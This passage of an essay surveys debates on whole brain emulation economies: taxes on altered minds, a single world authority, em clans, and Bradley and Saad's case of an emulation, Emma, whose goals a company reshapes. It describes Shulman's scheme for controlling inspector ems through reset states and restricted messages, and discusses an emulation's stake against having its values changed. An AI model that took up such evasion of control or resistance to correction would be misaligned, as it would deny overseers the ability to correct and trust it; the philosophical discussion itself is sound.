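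In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that shared values are hard to maintain. Families and firms maintain them better than nations do, and parts of a large system that adapt to different tasks tend to develop different values. A group that kept replacing its members with copies of one standard mind would lose what the others had learned, so it would innovate less. Evolution has already adapted people to work in loyal teams, so he suspects that more loyalty would reduce something else, such as mental agility. Property rights and contracts could provide most of the same benefits, because an em could agree before its creation to end when it could no longer cover its expenses.

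Hanson makes a good case that superorganisms would not grow to include everyone. But a group wouldn't need to be that large to displace ordinary ems in one industry after another, and he accepts that em organisations might be somewhat larger than human ones.

### Laws and taxes

A government could forbid altered minds, but Bostrom thinks a ban would be costly if they did many jobs better. He prefers to tax them and subsidise minds of the kind we value. If an altered mind does an em's work for a fraction c of the cost, the tax has to be at least

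1/c − 1

of that cost to remove the advantage. For an em that is 10% cheaper, 11% is enough. For one that costs half as much, the rate is 100%, and for one that costs a hundredth as much it is 9,900%. A tax could therefore protect ordinary ems from small improvements, but against large ones it would amount to a ban.

The government would also have to know which minds someone had altered. Learning changes an em's synapses every day, so a difference from its original scan would not prove tampering. Inspectors could check the cell models and update rules, which learning does not change, but someone who edited the synapses directly could claim that the changes came from learning.

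A law in one country would also face the foreign competition that Shulman expected to defeat national bans. If a country that permits altered minds doubles its economy every month, and one that restricts them manages 10% fewer doublings, the ratio of the first economy to the second will grow about 2.3-fold in a year and more than fivefold in two. In Bostrom's terms, selection would act on countries instead of individuals. Some countries might abandon their restrictions in advance because they expected to lose.

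The law would also have to last for what ems experience as a very long time. Caplan made a similar point about human property. If each generation of ems has a 0.5% chance of seizing it, and about a hundred generations pass in a calendar year, the chance that they seize it that year is about 40%. A ban on redesign with the same chance of collapse per generation would be just as fragile, so it would need renewed support from each generation.

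Bostrom gives three reasons not to rely on the market to preserve human-like minds. Powerful altered minds might rob the others, people who value play might gradually stop valuing it, and everyone might wait for someone else to pay for preserving human-like minds.

### A single world authority

Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-maker at the top, could control this kind of evolution. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or even a widely shared, self-enforcing moral code. It would need to have no outside rivals and to prevent any group inside it from overthrowing its rules. It could allow some altered minds as long as it stopped them from taking over the resources that human-like minds depend on.

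Shulman suggests how ems could enforce such an arrangement. Each member state would contribute copies of officials it trusted to joint inspection teams, and any inspector could alert the rest of the world to a violation. The inspectors could send only short public messages, which would make it hard to pass on secrets in code. The teams would also regularly return to a saved state, so they couldn't use what they had learned to plan an attack.

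Shulman suggests that a government might employ one loyal copy as an inspector for each of the other residents, so inspectors would make up half the population. A world authority with no rivals could sustain this, but a single country in a competitive market could not. He also warns that the same methods could create a permanent totalitarian state.

Hanson's doubts about large-scale loyalty also apply to a world authority. If shared values are too hard to maintain across a whole civilisation, superorganisms are less likely to dominate the world, but the authority would find it harder to recruit inspectors it could trust indefinitely. It would also have to exist before altered minds became powerful enough to resist it. In her talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon presented joint work with Shulman in which they described emulation as "not a stable resting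 point".

### Clans and the fear of alteration

Even without a world authority, ems might protect themselves. Hanson thinks all the copies of one person could form a clan with shared finances and political representation. A clan might refuse to let anyone alter its members, and it could control its own saved copies. But it would need enough income or savings to survive when altered ems from other clans did the same work for less.

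If each of the 1,000 or so dominant clans in Hanson's scenario independently had a 1% chance of accepting a profitable alteration, the chance of all of them refusing would be about one in 23,000. Refusal by nearly every clan would protect ordinary ems only if the few that accepted couldn't take over the other clans' jobs. Alexander makes the same point about individuals, writing that an em economy could ignore the moral horror of 99% of people by copying the 1% who don't object.

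A clan that lost its work could live on its investments and run its members slowly to save money. They would stay as they were but make up a shrinking share of the economy.

Many ems might fear being altered more than being deleted. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a teleporter that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards saying that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that she dies. An em who agrees with the first group may not mind being deleted if an identical copy continues. An altered successor offers less comfort, since it might no longer care about her family or projects.

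This fear could stop redesign only if ems had a legal right to refuse and almost all of them used it. Engineers could weaken the fear by making changes reversible, like Hanson's switch for sexuality, or by starting with temporary copies that would end within the hour anyway. They could also remove the fear, and only one em would have to agree to that first change.

### The ethics of changing someone's goals

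Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, ask what a company would owe an emulation whose goals it wanted to change. They imagine a company, OpenMind, that builds an emulation named Emma from scans of thousands of volunteers and then tries to align her goals with human values. When Emma makes a choice the company dislikes, it erases her memory, adjusts her parameters and tests her again. Its automated training induces stress or fear whenever she has an unwanted thought, until the thoughts stop. She ends up deeply committed to her new values and strongly averse to reflecting on them.

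Bradley and Saad call this brainwashing. If Emma comes to believe that humans should not dominate AI systems, for example, OpenMind deletes the belief without giving her any reason to reject it. They also argue that the company wrongs her by stunting her ability to improve herself and revise her values. Giving her a better memory doesn't make up for this, because OpenMind is still choosing her abilities for its own benefit.

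One reply is that a mind made to love its work isn't wronged by doing it. Bradley and Saad discuss a thought experiment by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza about Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft whose greatest joy is to dive into the sun and send back data. Even if creating Sun Probe were acceptable, which they doubt, Emma would be different because nobody can build her with the right values from the start, so OpenMind has to change a mind that already exists. A being designed to serve might also lack self-respect, or never get a chance to reconsider what it wants.

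Consent has a similar problem, because Emma cannot agree beforehand to the process that makes her agreeable. This objection is weaker for Hanson's ems. Emma begins as an incoherent mixture of many brains, but an em copied from one adult could consider a tweak before anyone made it. An unaltered copy could then meet the altered one and say whether she still approved of the change. This safeguard would weaken as tweaks accumulated, since the original might not recognise her distant successor, and the successor might object to a stranger deciding its future.

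A company might instead argue that if it holds back, less scrupulous rivals will win. Bradley and Saad answer that this excuse is self-fulfilling, because the race exists only while companies act on it. They concede that the ethics of such races are difficult. In an em economy, a firm that held back alone might quickly go out of business, so their answer is strongest where firms can hold one another to the same rule.

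Some people, including Caplan, doubt that simulated humans would be conscious. Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to put the chance that Emma is conscious and has moral interests at 50% or more. They think it unreasonable to go below 1% for the chance that her interests matter as much as an ordinary human's, and they argue that even 1% is enough to require a justification. If a firm altered ten million copies, the expected number of victims at a 1% chance would be 100,000, though the actual number would probably be zero or ten million.
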